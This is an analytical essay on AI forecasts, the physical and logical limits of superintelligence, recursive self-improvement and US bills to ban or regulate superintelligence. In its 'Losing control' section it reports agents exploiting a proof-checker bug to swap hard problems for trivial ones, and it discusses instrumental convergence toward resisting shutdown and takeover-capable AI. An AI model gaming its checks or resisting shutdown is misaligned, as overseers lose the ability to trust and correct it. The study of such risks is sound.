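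| Amodei, October 2024 | "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026 | not by early December 2026 |
| Altman, October 2025 | an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 | met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| Marcus, 2024 | checkable answers would help mathematics more than other fields | correct so far |
| The mathematician Terence Tao, recently | an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis perhaps in 2050 | proved in November 2026 |
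| Metaculus forecasters, July 2026 | the Riemann hypothesis settled in the 2040s | proved four months later |
| Superforecasters, autumn 2026 | 10% chance of another Millennium problem solved by the end of the year | solved in November 2026 |

Some of these forecasts are easier to judge than others. Amodei said only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, so its absence does not refute him. He still expected it soon when he wrote in 2026. A single event cannot refute a 10% forecast either, since about a tenth of the events given that chance should happen. The superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, did badly here but no worse than the AI models. According to Mowshowitz, Claude estimated the chance of a proof within about 40 days at 0.05% and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

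The lab leaders have done better at predicting particular abilities than at predicting when AI will surpass human intelligence. Outsiders underestimated AI's progress in mathematics by decades. But Tao is not hostile to AI, and most of the others in the lower half of the table are not critics of the labs, so their mistakes are better evidence of how surprising the year was than of whether Narayanan or Newport is right. Those two have mostly predicted AI's effects on society, for which evidence takes longer to appear.

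The best-known sceptical statistic comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which surveyed 475 people, mostly researchers, for a report published in March 2025. Of those who answered, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about a method and gave no date, so people are mistaken when they quote the result, as they sometimes do, as a forecast that AGI is far off or as one that the past year has refuted. Developers have since made their models larger, but they have also trained them by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and given them tools and ways of keeping notes. If those additions were essential, the majority was right about scaling even if AGI arrives next year.

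In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel about a more definite milestone: AI that beats professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The dates would be later without that assumption. For example, someone who gives the milestone an 80% chance of arriving by 2100, and names 2050 as the midpoint if it does, gives it only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050.

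The panel answered before nearly all of the year's mathematical results, and many of its members may have shortened their forecasts since. It is less clear how much they should. The milestone requires AI to reach a given level in every occupation, so it is met only when AI reaches that level in the last one. AI could overtake mathematicians, programmers and accountants in the next two years and still fall short of the best diplomats or family therapists for another twenty.

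## Would far greater intelligence mean god-like power?

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI that does every desk job better than most professionals. Such an AI would be very useful, but few people would call it a god. Hogarth's phrase "God-like AI" suggests much more, combining at least three ideas: knowing everything, being able to do anything, and being beyond human control. No physical machine could be all-knowing or all-powerful, but people could still lose control of one that fell far short of both.

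### Knowing everything

Logic alone rules out omniscience, because no general method can tell whether any given program will run forever. This limit is one reason that no machine can implement the theoretical agent AIXI. Genewein and colleagues list it among the limits that would apply to any superintelligence.

Other questions have answers that a machine could find, but not in any reasonable time. Suppose a company has 64 possible building sites, each of which affects the value of the others, and the only way to find the best combination of sites is to check every combination. Each extra site doubles the number of combinations. The table compares a computer that checks a trillion combinations a second with one that is a billion times faster.

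| Sites | Combinations | A trillion checks a second | A billion times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 7 months | 0.02 seconds |
| 94 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 630 million years | 7½ months |
| 200 | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | 5 × 10⁴⁰ years | 5 × 10³¹ years |

In about the same time, the faster computer can deal with only 30 more sites.

This assumes there is no shortcut. Mathematicians have proved that the work needed to play chess perfectly grows exponentially as the board gets larger. For many practical problems, nobody knows whether a shortcut exists. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that any method for solving a standard logic puzzle takes exponentially long in the worst cases. Even if a refutation is right, the work might still grow too fast for any computer.

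An answer can also be very good without being perfect. No machine will ever play provably perfect chess on an ordinary board, because there are too many possible games to search, yet programs that search a tiny fraction of them beat every human. Genewein and colleagues conclude that we can infer little from such limits about what a superintelligence could do in practice. Often the only way to learn how good an approximation can be is to find one and run it.

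Some questions can't be answered without more evidence, however clever the investigator is. Suppose a casino wants to know whether a coin is fair or lands heads 51% of the time. To detect a biased coin 80% of the time, while calling a fair coin biased only 5% of the time, it needs about 15,000 tosses. More intelligence would not reduce that number, because the best possible test is to count the heads. A clever investigator might weigh the coin, but that would be new evidence. Clinical trials often need thousands of patients for the same reason.

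### Doing anything

Physics limits what a machine can do as well as what it can know. No signal travels faster than light, so a machine on Earth would wait at least six minutes for a reply from Mars. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules (the Landauer limit). A one-gigawatt data centre at that temperature could erase no more than about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second. Existing chips use far more energy per bit than the Landauer limit requires, so it leaves room for enormous improvement in efficiency.

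The time needed for experiments and construction is a tighter limit in practice. Mice live for two or three years, so testing whether a drug prolongs their lives takes about that long. A machine could skip the experiment if it could simulate a mouse accurately enough, but Genewein and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this for complex systems such as organisms, economies and the weather. Factories also take time to build, and they need materials that must be mined and transported.

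Omnipotence is impossible, but as Genewein and colleagues say, none of these limits shows whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate.

### How much power that leaves

Power can matter a great deal without being unlimited. In the First Opium War, for example, Britain defeated the far more populous Qing empire with steamships and better guns.

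Genewein and colleagues estimate how much AI's effective computing power could grow if recent trends continued. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms get about three times as much out of it. Together, these multiply to roughly a tenfold increase a year, or ten billion times over a decade. For every copy of an AI system that can run today, about ten billion could then run, which is more than the number of people alive.

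That decade is hard to believe, because spending that multiplies by 2.5 each year would be nearly 10,000 times as high by the end. If companies started at $100 billion a year, they would end up spending several times the current output of the world economy. Genewein and colleagues therefore also give a figure that does not depend on rising investment. If the cost of a fixed amount of AI work keeps falling fourfold a year, work that costs $1 billion now will cost just under $1,000 in ten years. Almost anyone could then afford projects like those behind this autumn's proofs, even if the best models did not improve.

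Cheap expert work on that scale would change a great deal, though it could not make cells grow faster or persuade a planning committee. Rivals would also have access to it. A government or company would gain the most power over others if it had this capability well before they did, so how fast AI improves matters as much as how capable it eventually becomes.

### Routes to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. Developers could follow several at once.

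- They could scale up existing methods, using more computing power, larger models and more data.
- They could discover new methods, as different from today's as today's are from the expert systems of the 1980s.
- They could organise many human-level systems into a group, like a company, that achieves more than any of its members.
- They could use AI to improve AI, the loop that Good described in 1965.

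The last of these, recursive self-improvement, can take several forms. An AI system can rewrite its own code, or write textbooks, proofs and practice problems that help train its successor. A group of systems can specialise, then use the time saved to grow and specialise further. Genewein and colleagues think weak forms of self-improvement are already under way, since AI helps design chips and write research code.

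### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

I. J. Good did not say how fast his intelligence explosion would be, and a feedback loop does not have to produce explosive growth. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that the existence of such a loop "supplies no growth law by itself".

In a simple model, the outcome depends on how quickly software improvements get harder to find. Suppose that AI does all the research on AI software and that the number of chips stays fixed. Each time the software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. But the easiest improvements come first, so each doubling in efficiency takes more work than the last. Because the workforce also doubles each time, the doublings come faster if each takes less than twice as much work as the one before, and more slowly if each takes more than twice as much.

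| Doubling | Work grows 1.4 times | Work grows 2 times | Work grows 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Third | 6 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 12 months | 96 months |
| Fifth | 3 months | 12 months | 192 months |

When the work grows only 1.4 times, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and they call the point where it becomes infinite a singularity. Nothing physical can reach that point. Genewein and colleagues expect an S-shaped curve, in which growth accelerates, meets some obstacle and levels off, but they say nobody knows where growth would start to level off.

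Economists summarise the same condition with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. The loop accelerates when r is greater than 1, and the columns above correspond to r values of 2, 1 and 0.5. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that people often estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs.

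That estimate may be too high. Some new algorithms save little computing power in small training runs but a lot in large ones, and companies have been making their runs larger every year. Part of the measured gain therefore comes from extra computing power, which would hardly grow during an explosion driven by software alone. Davidson gives an example with invented figures, in which an apparent gain of about 3.3 times shrinks to 2.5 times once computing power is held constant. With those figures, r would fall by about a quarter, so an estimate of 1.2 would become 0.9, which is too low for an explosion. Davidson guesses that the real effect is small. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists as future work estimating the condition for self-sustaining acceleration in a model that includes economic feedback.

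### Thorstad's objections and the main frictions

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that sustained accelerating growth in machine intelligence is an extraordinary claim and that its defenders have not supported it. He says that good ideas become harder to find, that one slow step can hold up a whole process, and that physical resources run out. He also points out that huge increases in computing power have often produced modest gains. Chess programs, for example, improved at a roughly steady rate while their computing power grew exponentially.

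The objection that ideas become harder to find is a claim about which column describes AI research, since the model already includes this effect. The best-known evidence for it comes from computer chips. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. They argue that human researchers take years to train, whereas a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers after little more than a year of growth at recent rates.

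Thorstad's point about slow steps is harder to answer. The model assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much research, but the researchers may spend most of their time waiting for experiments on the same chips. Genewein and colleagues accept that even purely digital researchers would have to wait for larger and larger experiments. They list seven frictions and, for each, something that might offset it.

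| Friction | How it could slow progress | What might offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | developers run short of good new text | simulations and material that AI generates |
| Money and resources | investment, chips and energy cannot keep growing as fast | income from AI and greater efficiency |
| Limits of neural networks | current methods may not reach even AGI | new methods |
| Harder research | the easy discoveries are gone | large numbers of AI researchers |
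| Abstraction barrier | models trained on human concepts may not form new ones | learning directly from the physical world |
| Evaluation | nobody can reliably score general ability above the human level | tests that AI writes, or open-ended goals such as scientific progress |
| Deliberate slowdown | accidents or public anger lead governments to intervene | competition between companies and countries |

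Better data may contribute more to AI progress than better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it only 3.7 times as efficient. If the same holds for the largest models, redesigning models alone would miss the larger source of progress. But AI can also select and write training data.

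To illustrate the abstraction barrier, Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained only on what people knew before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity. They are probably right, but a human scholar shut in a library with the same books would fail too. People needed centuries of observation as well as thought, which suggests that the model and the scholar may both fail for lack of access to the world.

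An improvement loop needs a way to tell a better system from a worse one, and there are already signs that this is a problem. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Evidence that the loop has started

Two results from the autumn of 2026 bear on whether AI is speeding up its own development. One is in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), in which OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pretraining is the first stage of training, before a model learns to follow instructions or to solve problems by trial and error.

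Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models, tested on a sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If the scale uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability that a model typically gave to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2% a year before the change and by about 17% a year after it.

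AI may not be the cause of the fast progress. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. It may then have solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. If so, progress should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. If AI systems doing research are responsible, progress should stay fast or get faster, so the next few models will help show which explanation is right.

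Loss also doesn't measure much of what makes a model useful. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because o3 had more training by trial and error. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model could do far more. Mowshowitz also reports a worry that the recent bend is an artefact of the measurement. He doubts this, but OpenAI admits that its test sample is small.

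Broader measures of ability have sped up too, but the timing makes it harder to credit AI systems that do research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist found that OpenAI's progress on an index combining many benchmarks roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when AI agents were still too weak to help much. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have adopted large-scale training in reasoning later than OpenAI did. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models on three of its four measures. On the fourth, models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools.

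The second result comes from a more direct test of part of the loop. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI chooses experiments. In each of eight AI research tasks, a model decided what to try and interpreted the results, while a separate AI system wrote and ran the code. A total of 24 human experts did the same job with the same coding system, and the best human attempt at each task became the standard. Every attempt had up to 40 hours on one powerful chip.

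Claude Opus 5.5 used its computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempts. At that rate, it would need about 17 hours to match a result that took an expert 40. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% range from 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that.

The models are reaching good answers much sooner, but their final results have not accelerated in the same way. If we ignore computing time, their scores relative to the expert have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout.

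Jaffe and Sherburn also put their efficiency trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. This raised the model's estimated chance that better research judgement alone would produce a runaway loop from 51% to 88%, and moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive, and it assumes that the trend will continue and that it holds for research inside the leading companies.

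That second condition is demanding. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and easily verified results, and they gave the models the problems to work on. A chief scientist has to decide which problems deserve a thousand times as much computing power, and may wait months to learn whether the choice was right. The experts also worked without AI advice, which few of them would do in their normal work. Neither TasteVal nor pretraining loss measures how fast a whole company's research moves, or how much power an AI would have outside the laboratory.

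### Losing control without omnipotence

In 1988 a graduate student released a small self-copying program that spread across the early internet before he or anyone else could stop it. The program had no intelligence. People lose control of a system when it gets past their safeguards, which may take very little ability if the safeguards are poor.

Genewein and colleagues describe a recent experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove harder and harder conjectures for a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a difficult problem with a trivial one. The trick spread through the group, and agents used it because they were stuck on the mathematics. Other agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they could not stop the cheating.

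A more capable system might also have reasons to resist control. More money and computing power would help it achieve almost any goal, and it would have a harder time if someone switched it off. Researchers call the tendency to seek resources and avoid shutdown instrumental convergence. They have designed agents that would in theory accept correction or be indifferent to interruption, but Genewein and colleagues say that turning these designs into practical guarantees for the most advanced systems remains an open challenge.

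Another proposal is to build an "oracle", a machine that answers questions and pursues no goals of its own. This would remove some dangers, but its answers would still affect the world. An oracle trained only to predict accurately might improve its accuracy by steering its users towards questions with more predictable answers. Its owners would also be under pressure to let it act on its own, because human supervision is slow and expensive.

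Recursive self-improvement would make supervision harder even if no single system tried to escape. In the fastest column of the growth table, the fifth doubling takes three months. A team that needed six months to examine each version would already be two versions behind. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight while they are unsure how to align AI with human intentions. Kaplan is the chief science officer of Anthropic, which could itself create this danger.

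### "Overwhelming" superintelligence

Some people who fear an AI takeover think the word "superintelligence" has become too weak to describe what they fear. Others now use it for systems that are superb at programming but lose track of long projects. They propose "overwhelming superintelligence" for AI that far outclasses humanity as a whole. People could not resist such an AI unless they had greatly increased their own intelligence or built far stronger defences. A moderate superintelligence would be more capable than any one person, but its makers might manage to run it safely if they were careful.

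Distinguishing moderate from overwhelming superintelligence helps because arguments about one often do not apply to the other. Someone who says that nobody could control a superintelligence probably means the overwhelming kind, while a company that expects to sell one within two years probably means something more moderate. The moderate kind could still be dangerous. Thousands of copies might gradually gain influence by being useful, or might build an overwhelming successor if they obtained enough computing power. People would need different precautions against a moderate system that could build an overwhelming one than against the overwhelming system itself.

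A common objection is that whether an AI is "overwhelming" depends on the world as well as on the AI. An AI intelligent enough to take over a country with neglected computer systems might still fail against a country that had prepared for it. The rival term "takeover-capable AI" avoids this problem by naming the outcome people fear. Both terms leave it unclear what counts as one AI. This matters because a thousand modest systems that coordinate well may be more dangerous than a single brilliant one.

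The proposal also barely addresses who would be in charge. An overwhelming superintelligence that obeyed its owner perfectly would be under human control, but everyone else would be at the owner's mercy.

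## Can rules be written around superintelligence?

Many people would rather nobody owned an overwhelming superintelligence, even an obedient one. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, called for a ban on building one. A law enacting that ban would have to define what it covers.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" and sets two conditions for lifting it: broad scientific agreement that the work can go ahead "safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". A paragraph of context describes what the companies want to build as a system that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which is close to Bostrom's definition.

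*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists an unusual mixture of first signatories: the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and five Nobel laureates. More than 133,000 people have now signed.

If the sentence became law, nobody could say which actions it forbade. A company finds out what a model can do after training it, so a training run that will produce a superintelligence may look the same at the start as one that will produce a slightly better assistant. A court could punish companies for announcing the goal, but they could avoid punishment by no longer announcing it.

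The conditions for lifting the ban are just as open to interpretation. If 80% of AI researchers thought a design was safe, but most AI safety specialists were among the other 20%, people would disagree about whether that was a broad consensus. Public buy-in could mean a good result in an American opinion poll or a vote in every country. One signatory, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025), wants the risk of everyone dying to be "not zero, but far lower than it is now", which leaves the exact number open to argument. Even OpenAI and Microsoft's old contract provided for a panel to decide whether AGI had been reached.

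Campaigners can petition for a ban without settling any of this, as they did for years before a treaty defined "anti-personnel mine". Legislators do have to settle it, and two members of Congress have tried.

### A bill that defines the word

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released Astra, Bernie Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, bans any system that meets either of two definitions. The first covers AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The second covers AI able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity".

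The first definition sets a much lower bar than the Statement does. It uses "match" instead of "significantly outperform" and "a broad range" instead of "essentially all", so it describes a fairly undemanding form of AGI. Astra probably meets the definition if the comparison is with the median adult, but probably doesn't if it is with the best expert in each field. The sponsors' summary doesn't specify which comparison applies, and a person who misjudges this could face up to 20 years in prison.

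The second definition, like "takeover-capable AI", names the feared outcome. Nobody can test for that outcome directly, because an AI that passed the test would have caused the disaster. Evaluators could test only for the separate abilities involved, such as breaking into networks, and then judge how they might combine.

The bill also bans any system with a "precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first of the six it lists is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, points out that the sponsors' own press release describes today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI". By that description, the bill would outlaw systems that companies already use. The article also objects that the penalties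 cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

Sanders and Casar might accept the first point, since their bill would pause advanced AI development anyway until a new federal agency was ready to supervise it. But then the list of precursors determines what is illegal, and the definition of superintelligence hardly matters.

Others in Congress want to target recursive self-improvement, the precursor to superintelligence. Casar has said that a "skinny bill" against it might win Republican votes, and Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports that Representative Ro Khanna plans to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. Self-improvement is easier to detect than superintelligence because inspectors can look at how a laboratory works. They would still need to know how much help from AI is too much, since a ban on any help would cover a programmer who used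 a chatbot to fix a bug in the training code.

### Computing power

Most existing rules for advanced AI apply to models based on how much computing went into training them, and avoid the word "superintelligence". The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach that total in about a month. The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

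A developer can calculate this number before training begins, and an inspector can compare it with records of chips and electricity. A law that uses the number can therefore apply to a model that does not exist yet.

The threshold, however, measures the computation used to train a model, which is an increasingly poor guide to the model's ability. If algorithms go on improving about threefold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 10²⁵ in just over two years, and 4 × 10²³ in five. Models with the abilities that made the threshold seem sensible would soon fall below it.

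The July text of the FRONTIER Act makes this worse. It requires the regulator to consider advances in algorithms and hardware when setting the threshold, but allows her only to raise it. Cheaper chips are a reason to raise the threshold, because more harmless projects will cross it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, which she could not do. Under an earlier bill that also used 10²⁶, the Secretary of Energy could have proposed a new definition, but Congress would have had to approve it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The European Commission has more freedom, since it can change its threshold and designate models that fall below it.

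Developers could also stay under a limit on purpose. They could train a small new model on the answers of a large one, so that only the small run counts towards the new model's total. Or they could use the computing power after training, by running many copies or running each for longer on a problem. Clever software around a small model can also make up for a lack of computing power, as Frieder's contest entry did on Chollet's puzzles. The FRONTIER Act addresses part of the problem by counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) as well as the original run.

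A financial threshold leaves another gap. The duties to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit apply only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in the past three years and taken in more than $50 million. A company that followed Safe Superintelligence's plan to build a single product, and sold nothing until it was finished, could spend billions without having to publish a safety framework.

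### Dangerous abilities

The companies mostly base their own rules on lists of abilities they consider dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that have published such frameworks, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "critical" level for cybersecurity when it can find unknown flaws in well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

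OpenAI has said that Astra reached that level. It released the model anyway, with the most advanced cyber abilities blocked. No regulator had to approve these safeguards. The Next Web notes that the American government's review before release was voluntary, and that the European Commission gains the power to evaluate a model only once it is on the market.

A threshold like this is much closer to what people fear than a count of operations is, and testers can check it now. But Astra's rating covers only hacking and gives almost no information about whether the model is generally superhuman, because a narrow program could reach the same level. A very general model could also stay below every threshold on the list and still be dangerous in a way nobody had thought to include, perhaps by being extraordinarily good at winning officials' trust.

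Companies also set different thresholds for safeguards. According to *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Meta's framework calls for safeguards only when a model has every ability that a threat requires, while OpenAI or Anthropic may apply them when it has some of those abilities. One company might therefore hold back a model that has three of the four abilities an attack needs, while another might sell it.

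A company can also influence its score by choosing the test conditions. Astra's two scores on ARC Prize's games differed widely depending on the software around the model, so a developer that wanted a low score on a dangerous skill could choose the weaker set-up. Outside auditors would help, and the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire them, but auditors need agreed tests. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's review of OpenAI's proposals for federal rules, found that the most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, depend on methods that do not exist yet.

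Rules can instead compare each model with other models. The Trump administration has a voluntary scheme for "covered frontier models", which the Center for American Progress describes as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This avoids listing abilities, but "today's" is ambiguous. If officials compare new models with those that existed when the scheme was written, it will cover nearly every new model within a year or two. If they keep updating the comparison, last year's most dangerous model will drop out of the scheme even though its abilities haven't changed.

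### The rate of growth

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House, would introduce a third kind of limit. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what goes into developing their models. The centre could also require a given level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

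A speed limit on AI improvement would not require a definition of superintelligence. It would also address one fear about recursive self-improvement, that a new version will arrive before anyone has finished examining the last. But it would not cap the level a model eventually reaches. If ability could be measured on a single scale and the law let it grow by 10% a month, it would about triple in a year and grow about 300-fold in five. The limit would allow more time for supervision, but it would not prevent superintelligence.

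No such scale exists, so the choice of measure would matter a great deal. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, the models' efficiency doubled about every three months, but their final scores doubled only about every fifteen. If a law allowed ability to double once a year, these models would far exceed the limit when measured by efficiency but stay within it when measured by final score. Tests with a maximum score, such as Hendrycks and colleagues', cannot measure any further growth once a model reaches that maximum.

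Outsiders can still detect a change of pace on suitable tasks. According to Reason, METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because the company was using AI in its own research.

A company could try to evade a growth limit by keeping its best model to itself and releasing weaker versions at a lawful pace. The SAFE AI Act would address this by putting government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. Companies could also argue for slow-moving benchmarks. Limits on what goes into development, such as chips, would be easier to check, but they have the same weaknesses as a computing threshold.

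Delay is a bigger worry. Hashim and colleagues note that emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately, but that most of the Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. If models' efficiency at choosing experiments kept doubling every three months, it would increase 64-fold in that time.

### What the three proposals define

The three main proposals before Congress in December 2026 would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

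| Proposal | What it adds | Definition of AGI or superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised by Lori Trahan | licensed private bodies check the largest developers, with no binding federal safety standards | none in the July text |
| MONITOR Act, from Adam Schiff | developers need approval before they release an advanced model | none reported |
| SAFE AI Act, from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | government evaluators, safety standards, liability and limits on growth | none reported |

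The July text of the FRONTIER Act defines 22 terms, including "property" and "model weight", but not AGI or superintelligence. The evidence for the other two is less direct. Hashim and colleagues' comparison mentions no definition of either word, and *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, describes the SAFE AI Act as a law about "frontier" models without using the word superintelligence.

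The sponsors do use such words elsewhere. In September, Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, wondered whether Congress was asleep "as we hurtle towards AGI and the unknown". Politicians seem to find these terms useful for explaining why a law is urgent, but leave them out of the law itself. President Trump has given them another reason to leave the terms out, since "super intelligence" in federal documents may now include software as basic as a spam filter.

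The FRONTIER Act's July text relies on "catastrophic risk" instead of superintelligence. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. Deaths can be counted, though people can still dispute whether a risk was foreseeable. The bill is still vague about "loss of control", which it leaves undefined even though developers would have to plan for it as a critical safety incident.

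### Present harms and open standards

Sinha argues that grand metaphors about AI misdirect public concern and derail the law. The definition of catastrophic risk partly supports this complaint. Software that wrongly stopped the benefits of 100,000 families, one at a time, would do great harm without causing an incident on the Act's list. So would a transcriber that put an invented sentence into the notes of one patient in every thousand. However, none of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so states could still regulate benefits software and hospitals. Critics can fairly say that Congress is spending its limited time on disasters.

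The law is full of vague words, which gives those who want a ban a good reply to the complaint that "superintelligence" is vague. Drivers must take reasonable care, for example, and courts apply that standard every day although nobody has listed all the ways of being careless. Sinha, arguing the other side, supplies another helpful example. The legal scholar Daniel Solove treats privacy as a cluster of related protections with no single common feature, yet lawmakers have managed to protect it.

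But open standards get much of their meaning from past cases. Judges know roughly what reasonable driving is because they have seen many accidents. They would have no such cases to draw on for the first superintelligence, and if the Statement's more worried signatories are right, humanity might not survive to learn from it.

Courts also tolerate less vagueness in laws that can send people to prison. In 2015 the US Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that depended on whether a crime carried a "serious potential risk" of injury. The court accepted that judges can apply such words to what a person actually did, but objected that this law made them imagine a typical version of the crime and assess that instead. Under a ban on traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, judges would have to imagine a machine nobody has seen. Rules enforced through licences, fines and orders to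 stop can use looser language, and the SAFE AI Act's sponsors propose civil penalties.

Supporters also reply that a ban needs only a clear line drawn well short of the danger. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran capped uranium enrichment at 3.67%, far below the about 90% typically used in weapons, so the negotiators did not have to agree on exactly when uranium becomes usable in a bomb. Similarly, a legislature could ban training runs above a certain size, or fully automated AI research, without defining superintelligence.

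I think this is the best argument for a ban, but it depends on knowing roughly how far away the danger is. Physicists could work out how long Iran would need to go from 3.67% to 90% enriched uranium. Nobody can do that for the gap between Astra and a superintelligence, so nobody knows how much safety margin a given limit provides. Setting the limit lower for safety also forbids more systems that are useful. Sanders and Casar set theirs so low that it probably forbids models people use now.

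### Governors who cannot follow the governed

Even a well-written rule needs someone able to apply it. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar minds. A legislature can let a central bank set interest rates because it can judge the bank's performance and take the power back. Citizens can hold a minister to account because they can follow the reasons she gives.

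Rost examines whether six requirements of good government, including accountability and the ability to correct mistakes, would still be met if a superintelligence received a limited share of official authority. He finds that four would fail, though better institutions might repair two of them by keeping the superintelligence's powers narrow and by helping the system survive shocks. Rost thinks the other two need new political theory. These are that citizens can understand the justification for the power over them, and that nobody has the unchecked ability to interfere in their lives, which even a perfectly kind superintelligence would have.

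Congress faces a different situation, because its bills would govern companies run by humans, who are no more intelligent as a group than the officials who inspect them. Few legislators understand reactors or aircraft, but regulators supervise them by hiring people who do. This approach would run into difficulty when no human expert could tell what a model was capable of, because the companies' managers would then know no more than the inspectors.

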